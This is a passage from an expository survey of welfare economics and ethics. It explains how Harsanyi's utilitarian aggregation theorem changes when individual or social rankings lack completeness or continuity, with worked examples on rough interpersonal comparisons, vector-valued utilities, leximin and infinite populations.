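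By strong independence, whether p is at least as good as q depends only on p − q, the list of changes in the probability of each outcome. The changes that make things at least as good form a cone, meaning that adding two of them gives another, and so does multiplying one by a positive number. A utility function is admissible if it gives every change in the cone a value of zero or more. When the ranking is complete and does not rank everything equally, the cone fills half of the space of changes, and only one function is admissible, up to the choice of zero and unit. An incomplete ranking has a narrower cone, so more functions are admissible.

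More than one set of utility functions can represent Ann's ranking. The ranking stays the same if we multiply one of her two functions by ten, or add a third that averages them. It would therefore be a mistake to count how many functions rank an option higher, or to average their values, because the result can depend on which set we use. Only agreement among all the functions is the same whichever set we use.

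### Harsanyi's theorem with gaps

Danan and colleagues put these sets into the setting of 1955. There are finitely many people and outcomes, one ranking for each person and one for society. Every ranking satisfies the axioms above and may have gaps. Nothing in the setting compares one person's welfare with another's. Their theorem says that semi-strong Pareto holds if and only if every function in society's set has the form

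u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where each uᵢ comes from person i's set, each weight θᵢ is zero or positive, and γ is a constant. Different functions in society's set may use different weights and different choices from the individual sets.

In the proof, semi-strong Pareto means that society's cone contains every change that lies in all the individual cones. A social utility function must therefore respect the overlap of the individual cones, so it is a sum of functions that each respect one person's cone, or a limit of such sums. A technical assumption rules out functions that are only limits of such sums. We can always satisfy this assumption when finitely many utility functions represent each person's ranking, or when people meet a condition of minimal agreement.

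Pareto indifference alone allows society to take two functions from each person's set, adding one with a positive weight and subtracting the other. In Danan and colleagues' example, person 1 has a single function u₁, and person 2 has two functions, a and b, and their mixtures. Society's function is u₁ + 2a − b, which no weighted sum with one function for each person can reproduce. This satisfies Pareto indifference because the example has no two different lotteries between which both people are indifferent. Gaps in people's preferences make indifference rarer, so a principle that applies only when everyone is indifferent constrains society much less.

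The weights are harder to interpret without completeness. When rankings are complete, Independent Prospects makes the weights unique once the utility scales are fixed. Now suppose that Ann cares about clean air and greenery and Bob cares about greenery and quiet, but neither knows how to trade one off against the other. Ann's set contains every mixture of an air score and a greenery score, and Bob's contains every mixture of a greenery score and a quiet score. Society maximises air + 2 × greenery + quiet. The air term must come from Ann's utility and the quiet term from Bob's, but the greenery term could come from either or both. The weights could therefore be 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob, 1 and 3, or anything in between that adds up to 4. Independent Prospects still holds, because some changes affect only the air and others only the quiet.

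Weights and utilities can also depend on each other. In another of their examples, society's set of utility functions contains ¾u₁ + ¼a, ¼u₁ + ¾b and the mixtures of these two. Society gives person 1 three quarters of the weight if person 2's utility function is a, and one quarter if it is b.

The theorem also doesn't determine how incomplete the social ranking is. The social ranking can be complete even if every individual's ranking is incomplete, as happens when it is based on one utility function from each person's set and one list of weights. It can also rank only the pairs that semi-strong Pareto requires it to rank, even if every individual's ranking is complete.

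### One rule for every profile

Mongin removed a similar freedom from the original theorem by requiring one rule to cover many profiles. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) extends this approach to people with sets of utility functions and first proves an impossibility. Suppose a rule assigns a social ranking to every profile of such sets, satisfies Pareto indifference, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two. If every social ranking is complete and satisfies strong independence, society is indifferent between all options in every profile.

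Danan's proof runs roughly as follows. With strong independence, the comparison of x with y depends only on the range of gains that each person's functions assign to the move from y to x. If society ranks x at least as high as y for some ranges, it must do so for any narrower ranges inside them. Suppose Ann's gain lies between 1 and 2 on her functions. Widen her range to run from −2 to 2, and make everyone else's range symmetric around zero in the same way. The move from y to x now has the same ranges of gains as the move from x to y, so a complete ranking must treat x and y as equally good. By the rule about narrower ranges, they are also equally good for the original gains. Since x and y were arbitrary, society is indifferent about everything.

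If society instead gives up completeness but satisfies semi-strong Pareto and continuity, the earlier formula becomes simpler, because the weights no longer depend on which utility functions are chosen. Society ranks x at least as high as y exactly when x's weighted sum of utilities is at least as high as y's for every list of weights in a fixed set and every choice of one utility function from each individual's set. Society cannot pick one of Ann's functions for her, so it leaves two options unranked when the choice among her functions changes which option has the higher weighted sum.

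### Rough comparisons between people

A set of weights is also a natural way to express that gains to different people are only roughly comparable. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that the literature had considered only full comparability or no comparability, although many ordinary judgements rely on something in between. Sen developed a continuum of intermediate assumptions.

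Suppose Ann and Bob each have a complete ranking and a VNM utility, and one unit for Ann counts as much as r units for Bob, where r can be anything from ½ to 2. A list (a, b) of Ann's and Bob's utilities is then worth ra + b in Bob's units. Society finds one list at least as good as another if its value is at least as high for every r in that range. The list (4, 0) is worth between 2 and 8, so it is better than (0, 1). But it cannot be ranked against (0, 3), because 3 lies between 2 and 8.

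| Rate r | (4, 0) against (0, 1) | (4, 0) against (0, 3) | (4, 0) against (0, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | Better | Better | Worse |
| Between ½ and 2 | Better | Unranked | Worse |
| Any positive number | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

The top row is the unweighted sum and the bottom row is strong Pareto. The middle row ranks some pairs on which Ann and Bob disagree, which strong Pareto never does. It also passes the test for a gap, since (4.1, 0) and (0, 3) are still unranked.

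*Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2013) derives rankings like the one in the middle row from an incomplete individual preorder. The working paper behind it, *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010), starts from psychophysical states, which include a person's personality, memories and values as well as their health and wealth. The individual preorder ranks lotteries over these states and satisfies strong independence. The social ranking must satisfy anonymity and semi-strong Pareto, mixing lotteries must preserve their order, and society must prefer any lottery that is better for everybody.

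Every social ranking that satisfies these axioms agrees with the averaging rule wherever that rule ranks two lotteries. The proof rotates everybody through all the positions, as the averaging proof for lists of utilities did. If the preorder has a multi-utility representation, the averaging rule ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the sum of expected utilities is at least as high for every function in the set. Each function applies to everyone, so it implies its own exchange rate between Ann and Bob. Together these rates make up a range, such as ½ to 2.

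Anonymity is weaker here than it was for utilities on a common scale, because a swap in Pivato's model exchanges people's minds as well as their circumstances. If Ann's and Bob's minds differ, four units for Ann is a different state from four units for Bob, so anonymity does not determine how (4, 0) compares with (0, 4).

Pivato's axioms allow a social ranking to fill the remaining gaps, for example by adopting the single rate r = 1, as long as it never contradicts the averaging rule. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, by contrast, Reduction to Prospects makes society inherit the gaps of the individual preorder. Pivato's *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (2011) starts from judgements that one person's gain is greater than another's, without using lotteries.

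Sen objects that VNM utilities mix welfare with attitudes to risk. In response, Pivato supposes that each person has a risk-neutral delegate with the same preferences when there is no risk. The delegate's VNM utility then equals the person's welfare. This works only if welfare has a scale on which risk neutrality is well defined, which Greaves doubts.

Whether a partial ranking settles a choice depends on the available options. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide a resource so that their utilities are any pair (a, b) with a² + b² = 100. A classical utilitarian picks the equal division, with about 7.07 each. With r between ½ and 2, a division is undominated if a small shift from it toward Bob would raise his utility by between ½ and 2 units for each unit Ann loses. These divisions run from (4.47, 8.94) to (8.94, 4.47). The ranking rules out the other three fifths or so of the curve, where one person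 has less than half as much utility as the other, but it does not rank the undominated divisions against each other.

### When the planner lacks the facts

In Pivato's second model, a complete individual preorder exists, and with it a precise scale for comparing Ann and Bob, but the planner knows only the probabilities of the possible scales. Given the true scale, the planner's ranking would satisfy the expected utility axioms, Pareto and anonymity, and would not rank everything equally. Two more conditions link the planner's rankings under different information. The rankings must fit together as expected values do, and the social value of an outcome must depend only on people's utility levels, by the same formula whichever scale is true. Under these conditions, the planner ranks outcomes by the sum of people's expected utilities, given what the planner knows.

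This ranking has no gaps. Suppose Bob's unit is certain, and Ann's is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much. Ann's unit is then worth 1.25 on average, so (4, 0) is worth 5 and beats both (0, 3) and (0, 4). But the probabilities of the exchange rates alone don't determine the ranking. If Ann's unit is certain instead, and Bob's is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much, the possible rates and their probabilities stay the same. Yet Bob's unit is now worth 1.25 on average, so (0, 4) beats (4, 0). The planner therefore needs probabilities for the size of each person's unit on one fixed scale. Pivato acknowledges that the model requires a correct probability distribution over people's utilities, which is a demanding requirement for a planner who lacks the facts.

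A planner can sometimes avoid the problem by letting people choose. If Ann's favourite is equally likely to be the library or the pool, and she gets a welfare of 1 from her favourite and 0 from the other, then choosing for her yields ½ on average and letting her choose yields 1. Pivato uses this argument to give personal liberty instrumental value within a theory in which only welfare matters.

### Pareto conditions for gaps

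Strong Pareto is too weak when individual rankings are incomplete, because it applies only when everyone finds one option at least as good as the other. Suppose the town can give Ann a unit of fame or a unit of love, and everyone else is indifferent. Strong Pareto permits society to rank either above the other, although the choice affects only Ann and she does not rank the two. Under Danan and colleagues' theorem, a planner could rank fame above love by keeping Ann's fame-leaning score and discarding her other one.

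*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, adds a condition to prevent this. If one person cannot rank p and q, and everyone else finds p at least as good as q, then q is not socially at least as good as p. When the others are indifferent, the condition applies in both directions, so society must leave p and q unranked. Together with strong Pareto and strong independence, the condition yields the sum of vector-valued utilities mentioned earlier. Under that sum, society ranks changes that affect only Ann exactly as she does, and leaves unranked those she cannot rank.

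The condition gives sensible results when Bob has something at stake. Suppose Ann's two scores are on a common scale with Bob's utility, and Bob gains if Ann gets fame. If he gains 0.5, fame has the higher total on both of Ann's scores (1.17 against 0.33, and 0.83 against 0.67), so society prefers fame. If he gains only 0.2, fame still has the higher total on the first score but not on the second (0.53 against 0.67), so society does not rank the two. The condition rules out only society finding love at least as good as fame, so it allows both results.

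The condition has no implications when two or more people have gaps in their preferences. For those cases, Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a principle called Pareto\*, under which society does not find p at least as good as q if nobody does. Provided that there is a pair of outcomes that every function of every person ranks the same way, Pareto\* holds if and only if, for every combination of one function from each person's set, society's set contains a weighted sum of the functions in that combination. In Danan and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, every function in society's set comes from some such combination.

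For one direction, suppose nobody finds p at least as good as q. Then each person has a utility function that ranks q above p. Society's set contains a weighted sum of those functions, which also ranks q above p, so society does not find p at least as good as q. Pareto\* prevents a planner from discarding a utility function that everyone shares. If everyone has the same set of utility functions, semi-strong Pareto and Pareto\* together require society to adopt that set.

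But Pareto\* conflicts with anonymity, for much the same reason that Full Pareto needed its restriction on people who fare equally well. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same two scoring functions, one leaning towards fame and the other towards love. Under p, Ann gets fame and Bob gets love, and under q they trade places. Neither can rank p against q, so Pareto\* forbids society to rank them as equally good, but anonymity requires it to. The conflict arises because Pareto\* requires society to respect the combination that scores Ann's life by the fame-leaning function and Bob's by the love-leaning one. In Pivato's model, the same function always applies to both. If two people are alike in every relevant way, there seems to be no reason to value fame more highly in one life than in the other. Pareto\* is therefore more plausible for societies whose members' welfare cannot be compared.

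The gap between (4, 0) and (0, 3) comes entirely from the comparison of Ann's and Bob's units, and none of these conditions produces it. Ann and Bob each rank every option in this example, so the condition of McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas never applies, and it would be satisfied even if society used the single rate r = 1.

### Whether too much is left unranked

Almost every real policy has winners and losers, so a ranking with many gaps may be of little use. Suppose that any two people's units differ by a factor of at most two. If every scale within this limit is admissible, one of them counts every loser's unit twice as much as every winner's, so the ranking approves a policy only if its total gains are at least twice its total losses. But if the factors are facts the planner doesn't know, and the planner's expectation of them is the same for everyone, Pivato's second model approves any policy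 whose total gains exceed its total losses.

One reply is that the gaps reflect the comparisons assumed. Narrowing the range of r shrinks them, and at r = 1 they disappear. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, support this reply with a model in which groups as well as individuals have rankings. They assume that if two groups with no common members both prefer x to y, so does the combined group. Exchange rates between pairs of people must then be consistent. If Ann's unit is worth two of Bob's, and Bob's is worth three of Carol's, Ann's must be worth six of Carol's. When the individuals and enough pairs have complete rankings, larger groups do too. Baucells and Samet (2017), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, study which pairs are needed. Rough comparisons, however, become rougher along a chain. If Ann and Bob are comparable within a factor of two, and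 so are Bob and Carol, the chain makes Ann and Carol comparable only within a factor of four.

The reply is right about the averaging rule, whose only gaps come from the individual preorder. It does not apply to Danan and colleagues' theorem, which allows society to rank almost nothing even when everyone's own ranking is complete. The gaps in that case come from leaving the weights unset.

Some economists see incompleteness as an advantage. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, follow Sen in arguing that completeness is often too demanding in practice, as with pandemic response and global environmental policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. A partial ranking can still identify the policies that are better on every view in dispute.

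When a decision is due and the options are unranked, choosing freely between them can, over several choices, lead to a worse outcome. A town at (4, 0) may move to (0, 3), since neither is better, and then to (3.9, 0) for the same reason. It ends up with something worse than it started with, although each move was between unranked options.

Danan proposes a two-stage procedure. Society first uses the partial ranking, which satisfies strong independence. If that ranking does not compare the options, society uses a complete ranking that scores each option by the least favourable admissible weights and utilities. With weights that add up to 1 and a rate between ½ and 2, (4, 0) scores 4 × ⅓ ≈ 1.33 and (0, 3) scores 3 × ⅓ = 1, so the town picks (4, 0). Like Mononen's rule, which also uses the least favourable weights, the complete ranking violates strong independence and can prefer a coin toss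 between two unequal outcomes to either outcome.

The fallback also needs more information than the partial ranking does. Adding 100 to all of Ann's utilities does not change the partial ranking. But the two options become (104, 0), which the fallback scores at 34.67, and (100, 3), which it scores at 35.33, so the town now picks the second instead of the first. To use the fallback, the town must know who is worse off, which it cannot work out from a rough exchange rate between gains.

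## Dropping continuity

In the example of fame and love, two units of love were better for Ann than one unit of fame. Suppose she also cares about money, but only to break ties, so that no amount of money outweighs even the smallest gain in fame. She can have €1,000 for certain, or a lottery that gives her one unit of fame with probability ε and otherwise nothing. She takes the lottery even if ε is one in a trillion, and takes the money only if ε is 0. Continuity requires the money to be better than the lottery when ε is positive but small enough, so Ann violates it.

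Continuity is hard to test, because we can't tell from any list of choices what someone would do at a still smaller probability. Many economists treat it as a technical axiom, but it excludes views that people hold. Some say that no number of cured headaches could make up for a death. If they ranked risks to their own lives this way, they would never drive to a pharmacy for a headache tablet, since the trip slightly raises their chance of dying in a crash. Most of them would drive, which suggests that people's attitudes to their own risks are closer to continuity than their stated views on deaths and headaches.

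### Why gaps and continuity conflict

Continuity has two common versions:

- Archimedean condition: if p is better than q, then p mixed with a small enough chance of any other lottery r is still better than q.
- Mixture continuity: if p mixed with any chance of r, however small, is better than q, then p itself is at least as good as q.

The two versions of continuity are equivalent for complete rankings that satisfy strong independence, but they conflict for incomplete rankings. Suppose Ann's two scores are 1.33 and 0.67 for two units of fame, and 0.33 and 0.67 for one unit of love. She ranks the fame higher because one score is higher and the other is equal. Adding a 1% chance of getting nothing instead lowers the scores for fame to 1.32 and 0.66, and Ann can no longer rank the two options. Any smaller chance has the same effect. Her ranking therefore violates the Archimedean condition,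 although neither good is infinitely better than the other.

Ann could avoid this by calling an option better only when both scores are higher. She then cannot rank two units of fame against one unit of love. But two units plus any chance of a third are better than love on both scores, so mixture continuity requires two units to be at least as good as love. As the amount of fame rises, its comparison with love changes from unranked to better at two units. However Ann compares two units with love, she breaks one of the conditions. A complete ranking avoids the problem because the options are equally good at the point of change.

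The conflict is general. In 1971 David Schmeidler proved a theorem of this kind for rankings of any connected set of options, not only lotteries. *Continuity and completeness under risk* (Dubra 2011) uses it to show that, for any ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes that satisfies strong independence and puts at least one lottery above another, any two of completeness, the Archimedean condition and mixture continuity imply the third. *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola 2018) removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

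A short argument shows why the two continuity conditions force completeness. Suppose x is better than y, and let w be any other lottery.

1. Mix x with a growing chance of w. By the Archimedean condition, the mixtures are better than y at first. Let α be the chance of w at which this stops, or 1 if it never does.
2. By mixture continuity, the mixture at α is at least as good as y. If α is 1, this mixture is w itself, so w and y are ranked.
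3. If α is less than 1, the mixture at α cannot be better than y, because by the Archimedean condition we could then add a little more of w. The mixture is therefore exactly as good as y.
4. Since x is better than y, the mixture at α is better than the same mixture with y in place of x. So y is better than a mixture of y and w, and by strong independence y is better than w.

Either way, w and y are ranked. For any two lotteries p and q, the half-and-half mixture of x and q is better than that of y and q. We can therefore repeat the argument with these mixtures in place of x and y, and the half-and-half mixture of p and y in place of w. It follows that the mixtures of p and q with y are ranked, and by strong independence p and q are ranked in the same order.

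The multi-utility theorems for incomplete rankings use a closedness condition. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) proves that, for rankings that satisfy strong independence, this condition is equivalent to mixture continuity. Any incomplete ranking covered by these theorems must therefore violate the Archimedean condition, as Ann's does.

We could weaken the Archimedean condition by applying it only when r is worse than q. A ranking can then have gaps and still satisfy mixture continuity, but only if any two options that can each be ranked against a third can also be ranked against each other. This restriction is severe. It rules out Ann's ranking, for example, because she finds a unit of fame and a unit of love together better than either alone but cannot rank the two against each other.

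McCarthy and Mikkola regard the theorem as an impossibility result because they find the two continuity conditions about equally plausible. A theorist might choose whichever condition suits the application, or allow an option to be at least as good as another without being better or equally good. Some might take the theorem as a new argument for completeness or against strong independence. A theorist could also give up both continuity conditions, which requires a different kind of utility.

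### Utilities with several entries

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed how to do expected utility theory without continuity. A person's utility is a vector, a list of numbers, and two vectors are compared lexicographically. The vector with the higher first entry ranks higher, and later entries matter only if all earlier ones are equal. We compute the expected utility of a lottery separately for each entry.

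If Ann cares about fame first and uses money only to break ties, a unit of fame has utility (1, 0) and €1,000 has utility (0, 1000). A one-in-a-million chance of a unit of fame has expected utility (0.000001, 0), which is higher than (0, 1000) because the first numbers are compared first. Strong independence still holds, since multiplying two vectors by the same positive number, or adding the same vector to both, does not change which is higher.

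We can rescale these vectors in more ways than ordinary VNM utilities. We can multiply each entry by its own positive number and add any multiple of the fame entry to the money entry. For example, adding 50 times the fame entry to the money entry of every vector turns (1, 0) into (1, 50). The size of the money entry is therefore meaningful only when we compare options with equal fame.

Vectors can also represent gaps in a ranking if we allow some pairs of vectors to be unranked. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* gives an example, involving fame, love and money, in which both continuity and completeness fail. Ann's utility is a vector of her fame score, her love score and her amount of money. One vector is at least as high as another if both of its scores are at least as high and, when both scores are equal, its amount of money is also at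 least as high.

| Bundle | Score leaning to fame | Score leaning to love | Money | Compared with one unit of love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of love | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | – |
| One unit of love and €100 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 100 | Better |
| Two units of fame | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | Better |
| One unit of fame | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | Unranked |
| One unit of fame and €1,000,000 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1,000,000 | Unranked |

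Money affects Ann's preferences only between options that are otherwise tied. She prefers love with €100 to love alone, but a million euros does not change her preference between fame and love, because she is not indifferent between them.

A ranking has a vector-valued utility if and only if it satisfies strong independence. We can construct the utility from strong independence as follows. A lottery is a vector, the list of probabilities it gives to the outcomes, and the changes in these probabilities that Ann finds at least as good as no change form a cone. We can therefore let each lottery be its own utility and call one vector at least as high as another when the first minus the second lies in that cone. We then give equally good lotteries the same vector.

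McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*, give a more concrete form, in which utilities are matrices whose rows are compared lexicographically. One matrix is at least as high as another if each of its rows is at least as high as the corresponding row of the other. In the example, one row for Ann would contain the fame-leaning score, the love-leaning score and money, in that order, and the other row would put the love-leaning score first. Having more than one row allows gaps in comparability, while having more than one column allows infinite differences. An ordinary VNM utility is a matrix with one row and one column.

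### The aggregation theorem for vectors

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas generalise Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to such utilities. Everyone's ranking and society's ranking must satisfy strong independence, but they need not be complete or continuous, and the theorem uses no interpersonal comparisons. Let uᵢ be a vector-valued utility for person i. With a finite population, Pareto indifference holds if and only if society's ranking has a utility of the form

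U = L₁u₁ + L₂u₂ + … + Lₙuₙ.

Each Lᵢ is a linear map that takes the place of the weight aᵢ in Harsanyi's formula. It turns person i's vectors into social vectors in a way that preserves addition and multiplication by numbers. When all utilities are real numbers, the only such maps are multiplications by a number, so the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

| Condition on society | Property of the maps |
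|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Linear |
| Semi-strong Pareto | Also turn every change that is at least as good for a person into one that is at least as good for society |
| Strong Pareto | Also turn every improvement for a person into a social improvement |
| Strong Pareto and the condition on incomparability | Also keep unranked every change that the person cannot rank |

The condition on incomparability stops society from ranking fame against love when the choice affects only Ann and she cannot rank them. It also makes the formula a plain sum, because if each Lᵢ preserves person i's ranking exactly, including which options that person cannot rank, then Lᵢuᵢ is itself a utility for that person, and U is the sum of everyone's utilities.

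Without this condition, the formula might not be a sum of people's utilities. Suppose society averages Ann's scores for fame and love and adds the result to Bob's utility. The average is linear and rises with every improvement for Ann, so strong Pareto holds. But it gives 0.5 to one unit of fame and 0.5 to one unit of love, so it ranks them as equally good, while Ann leaves them unranked. The average is therefore not a utility for Ann. For this reason, the 2017 paper, which did not use the condition, obtained a sum only when individual rankings were complete.

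### The central step of the proof

For any two lotteries p and q, let d be the list of changes in individual utilities when moving from q to p, and let y be the change in society's utility. The proof uses the set of all such pairs (d, y) and their multiples.

1. The sum of two pairs in the collection is also in the collection. Suppose one pair is λ times the change from q to p and the other is μ times the change from q′ to p′. Their sum is λ + μ times the change from a mixture of q and q′ to a mixture of p and p′, with proportions λ/(λ + μ) and μ/(λ + μ) in both mixtures. This works because the utility of a mixture is the mixture of the utilities.
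2. If d is zero, everybody is indifferent between p and q, so by Pareto indifference y is zero too.
3. Suppose the collection contains both (d, y) and (d, y′). Subtracting one from the other gives (0, y − y′), which by step 1 is also in the collection. By step 2, y equals y′. The same list of gains therefore never has two conflicting social values.
4. We can now define L(d) as the one social value that goes with d. By step 1, L respects addition, and since the collection contains all multiples, L respects multiplication by numbers as well. It is a linear map.

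For any lotteries p and q, U(p) − U(q) is L applied to the list of people's gains from q to p. Holding q fixed, U is therefore L applied to the list of utilities, plus a constant. Any list of gains is the sum of n lists, each with one person's gain and zeros for everyone else. Since L is linear, it is the sum of maps L₁, …, Lₙ, one for each person.

For example, suppose a gain of 1 for Ann alone is worth 2 to society and a gain of 1 for Bob alone is worth 3. By step 1, a gain of 1 for both is worth 5. If some pair of lotteries gave both of them that gain and society valued it at 6, we could combine the lotteries into a new pair. Ann and Bob would both be indifferent between the two lotteries in the new pair, but society would not.

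The argument does not depend on whether one vector is higher than another, so it still holds when the ordering has gaps or differences are infinite. Completeness and continuity only guaranteed that the utilities were real numbers.

The stronger Pareto conditions do concern order, and under them the choice of scale for society's utility matters. Suppose Ann and Bob have exactly opposed interests and society leaves every pair of different options unranked. We could represent society's ranking by Ann's utility numbers, with the rule that no two different numbers are ranked. But no value on that scale is higher than another, so no map could turn a gain for Ann into a social improvement. The maps have the right properties if society's utility is instead the pair (Ann's utility, Bob's utility), where one pair is higher than another only when neither entry is lower and at least one is higher. The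 theorem guarantees only that some suitable scale for society exists.

### Ann first, Bob to break ties

Suppose Ann and Bob both have real-valued VNM utilities, and only society's ranking violates continuity. Society ranks options by Ann's utility and uses Bob's to break ties. In the town, the library has the vector (8, 0), the garden (6, 3) and the pool (0, 5), so society ranks them in that order, as Ann does. Multiplying Bob's utilities by a million would not change the ranking.

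This ranking is complete and satisfies strong independence. It also satisfies strong Pareto, because whenever Ann is indifferent, a gain for Bob is a social improvement. The theorem therefore applies, and the sum is

(u_Ann, 0) + (0, u_Bob).

Bob's weight is positive but smaller than any positive real fraction of Ann's. In Harsanyi's original theorem, strong Pareto makes every weight positive, and continuity for society makes the ratio of any two weights a real number. Without continuity, strong Pareto guarantees Bob's preferences influence only when Ann is indifferent. With these weights, society must choose any lottery that raises Ann's chance of getting the library instead of the pool by even one in a billion, whatever Bob loses.

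Ruling out this ranking requires comparisons between people. Suppose everyone's utilities are vectors on a common scale and anonymity holds. Then the earlier argument, in which Ann and Bob swap welfare levels, applies to the maps as it did to VNM utilities. It follows that both people have the same map and society ranks options by an unweighted total.

Anonymity therefore rules out giving one person infinite priority over others, but it allows one kind of benefit to have infinite priority over other kinds, as long as it has that priority in everybody's life.

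### Leximin as a total

Leximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, breaking ties by the welfare of the second worst off, and so on. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* shows that even this rule ranks outcomes by a total of individual utilities, where the utilities are vectors.

Each utility is a vector with one entry for each welfare level, ordered from lowest to highest. The utility of being at a level has −1 in that level's entry and 0 everywhere else. The sum of these vectors over everyone in society gives minus the number of people at each level. We compare these sums lexicographically.

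| Outcome | Entry for level 0 | Entry for level 3 | Entry for level 4 | Entry for level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0, 3) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (4, 4, 3) | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (4, 4, 0) | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The distributions (9, 0, 3) and (4, 4, 3) have entries of −1 and 0 for level 0, so (4, 4, 3) is better. When the levels themselves were VNM utilities, (9, 0, 3) was better, with a sum of 12 against 11. For (9, 0, 3) and (4, 4, 0), the entries for level 0 are equal, but the entries for level 3 are −1 and 0. This makes (4, 4, 0) better, because its second worst-off person is at 4 instead of 3.

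This version of leximin ranks lotteries by expected total utility, using the same vectors, so it satisfies strong independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. The rule based only on the worst-off person failed independence over a coin toss between (9, 0) and (0, 9). Here the coin toss gives each person an expected utility vector with −½ for level 0 and −½ for level 9. The total is −1 for each level, the same as for (9, 0), so the coin toss is as good as either outcome.

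The drawback is that the individual preorder must have the same extreme priorities. Level 3 for certain has 0 in the entry for level 0, while a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of level 0 and level 9 otherwise has −0.000001 there. The preorder therefore ranks the certain 3 above the gamble, even for someone deciding only for themselves, and almost nobody is this cautious. Egalitarians who favour leximin usually do so because of what the better off owe the worse off, and would not accept that prudence requires the same ranking within a single life.

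Infinite differences are more plausible when they are rarer. In population ethics, Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everyone has a life barely worth living. The single-ranking theorem extends to populations of different finite sizes if we treat nonexistence as an additional welfare state. If an excellent life has utility (1, 0), a life barely worth living (0, 1), and nonexistence (0, 0), a million lives barely worth living have a total of (0, 1,000,000). This is lower than (1, 0), so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow, even though each life barely worth living makes the outcome better.

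This view also has a drawback. Suppose a chain of lives leads from excellent to barely worth living, each only slightly worse than the one before. If enough lives at each step could be as good as one life a step above, we could multiply these numbers along the chain to find a number of barely good lives that is as good as one excellent life, which this view denies. So if the ranking is complete, at some step no number of slightly worse lives is as good as one slightly better life. With leximin, this is true at every step.

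### When probabilities are subjective

These results all assume agreed probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2023), in *Bayesian Social Aggregation with Non-Archimedean Utilities and Probabilities*, drop continuity when uncertainty is about which state of the world is actual. They characterise when society's ranking satisfies both statewise dominance and a Pareto condition based on people's preferences before the uncertainty resolves.

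The expected utilities in Pivato and Tchouante's theorem are elements of an ordered group, a system whose elements we can add, subtract and compare. Some elements may be infinitely larger than others, so the group can represent lexicographic preferences. It can also represent infinitesimal probabilities, which describe events that are possible but less likely than any event with an ordinary positive probability. The framework needs only finitely many states and assumes no structure on the set of outcomes.

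### Whether a total of vectors is a sum

If utilities can be vectors, classical utilitarianism, leximin and the rule that puts Ann first all rank options by the sum of people's utilities. This may suggest that the word "sum" no longer means much. Vectors are so flexible that even the squared-probability society, which violates strong independence, has an additive formula of a kind, because its ranking is determined by the average prospect, which is the sum of everyone's prospects, each divided by the number of people.

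McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas reply that a sum should increase when one part increases and the others stay the same, whatever those other parts are. The squared-probability society fails this test because it can prefer that Ann decline a gamble that is better for her and makes no difference to Bob. Leximin passes it, and so does the rule that puts Ann first. Representing social value as a total of vectors is therefore a substantive claim, since it implies that each person contributes separately and that people whom a choice does not affect have no influence on how society ranks the options.

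This reply justifies the word "sum" but not everything that utilitarians have meant by it. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas propose calling a social ranking utilitarian whenever it follows from their three axioms and an individual preorder that satisfies strong independence. On this definition, leximin is utilitarian. Yet utilitarians have usually held that enough small benefits to many people can outweigh a great harm to one. Under leximin, they cannot if the people who benefit are better off than the one harmed. In Harsanyi's theorem, continuity guarantees such trade-offs, so a utilitarian who relies on them has to defend continuity as an ethical premise.

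## Infinite populations

The results so far mostly concern finite populations, but some questions involve infinite ones. If humanity has no last generation, a theory that covers future people has to rank infinite lists of utilities. Some cosmological theories suggest a spatially infinite universe with infinitely many inhabited planets, and *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that some philosophers want moral theories to handle such worlds even if ours is finite. An infinite population can also represent a finite one. A planner who doesn't know Ann's preferences can treat each possible Ann, or type, as a separate member of society, with one type for each ranking she might have, so a society of two people may be modeled as having infinitely many members.

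### Why anonymity and strong Pareto conflict

Suppose there are infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that each even-numbered person has a utility of 1 and each odd-numbered person has a utility of 0. One rearrangement of these utilities gives person 1 the utility of person 2, person 2 that of person 4, person 4 that of person 6, and so on. It also gives person 3 the utility of person 1, person 5 that of person 3, and so on.

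| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility before | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Takes over the utility of person | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | … |
| Utility after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

Suppose infinitely many people have utility 0 and infinitely many have utility 1. Now raise person 1's utility from 0 to 1 and leave everyone else's unchanged. There are still infinitely many people at each level, so the new distribution is a rearrangement of the old one, and full anonymity implies that the two are equally good. But person 1 is better off and nobody is worse off, so strong Pareto implies that the new distribution is better. No social ranking can therefore satisfy both conditions. The argument uses no lotteries and assumes neither completeness nor continuity, so dropping those axioms doesn't remove the conflict.

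In a finite population, rearranging utilities never changes how many people are at 1, but here that number is infinite both before and after. Finite anonymity covers only rearrangements that move finitely many people. It avoids the conflict because those people have the same total utility before and after, so none of them can gain unless another loses.

### Giving up equal treatment

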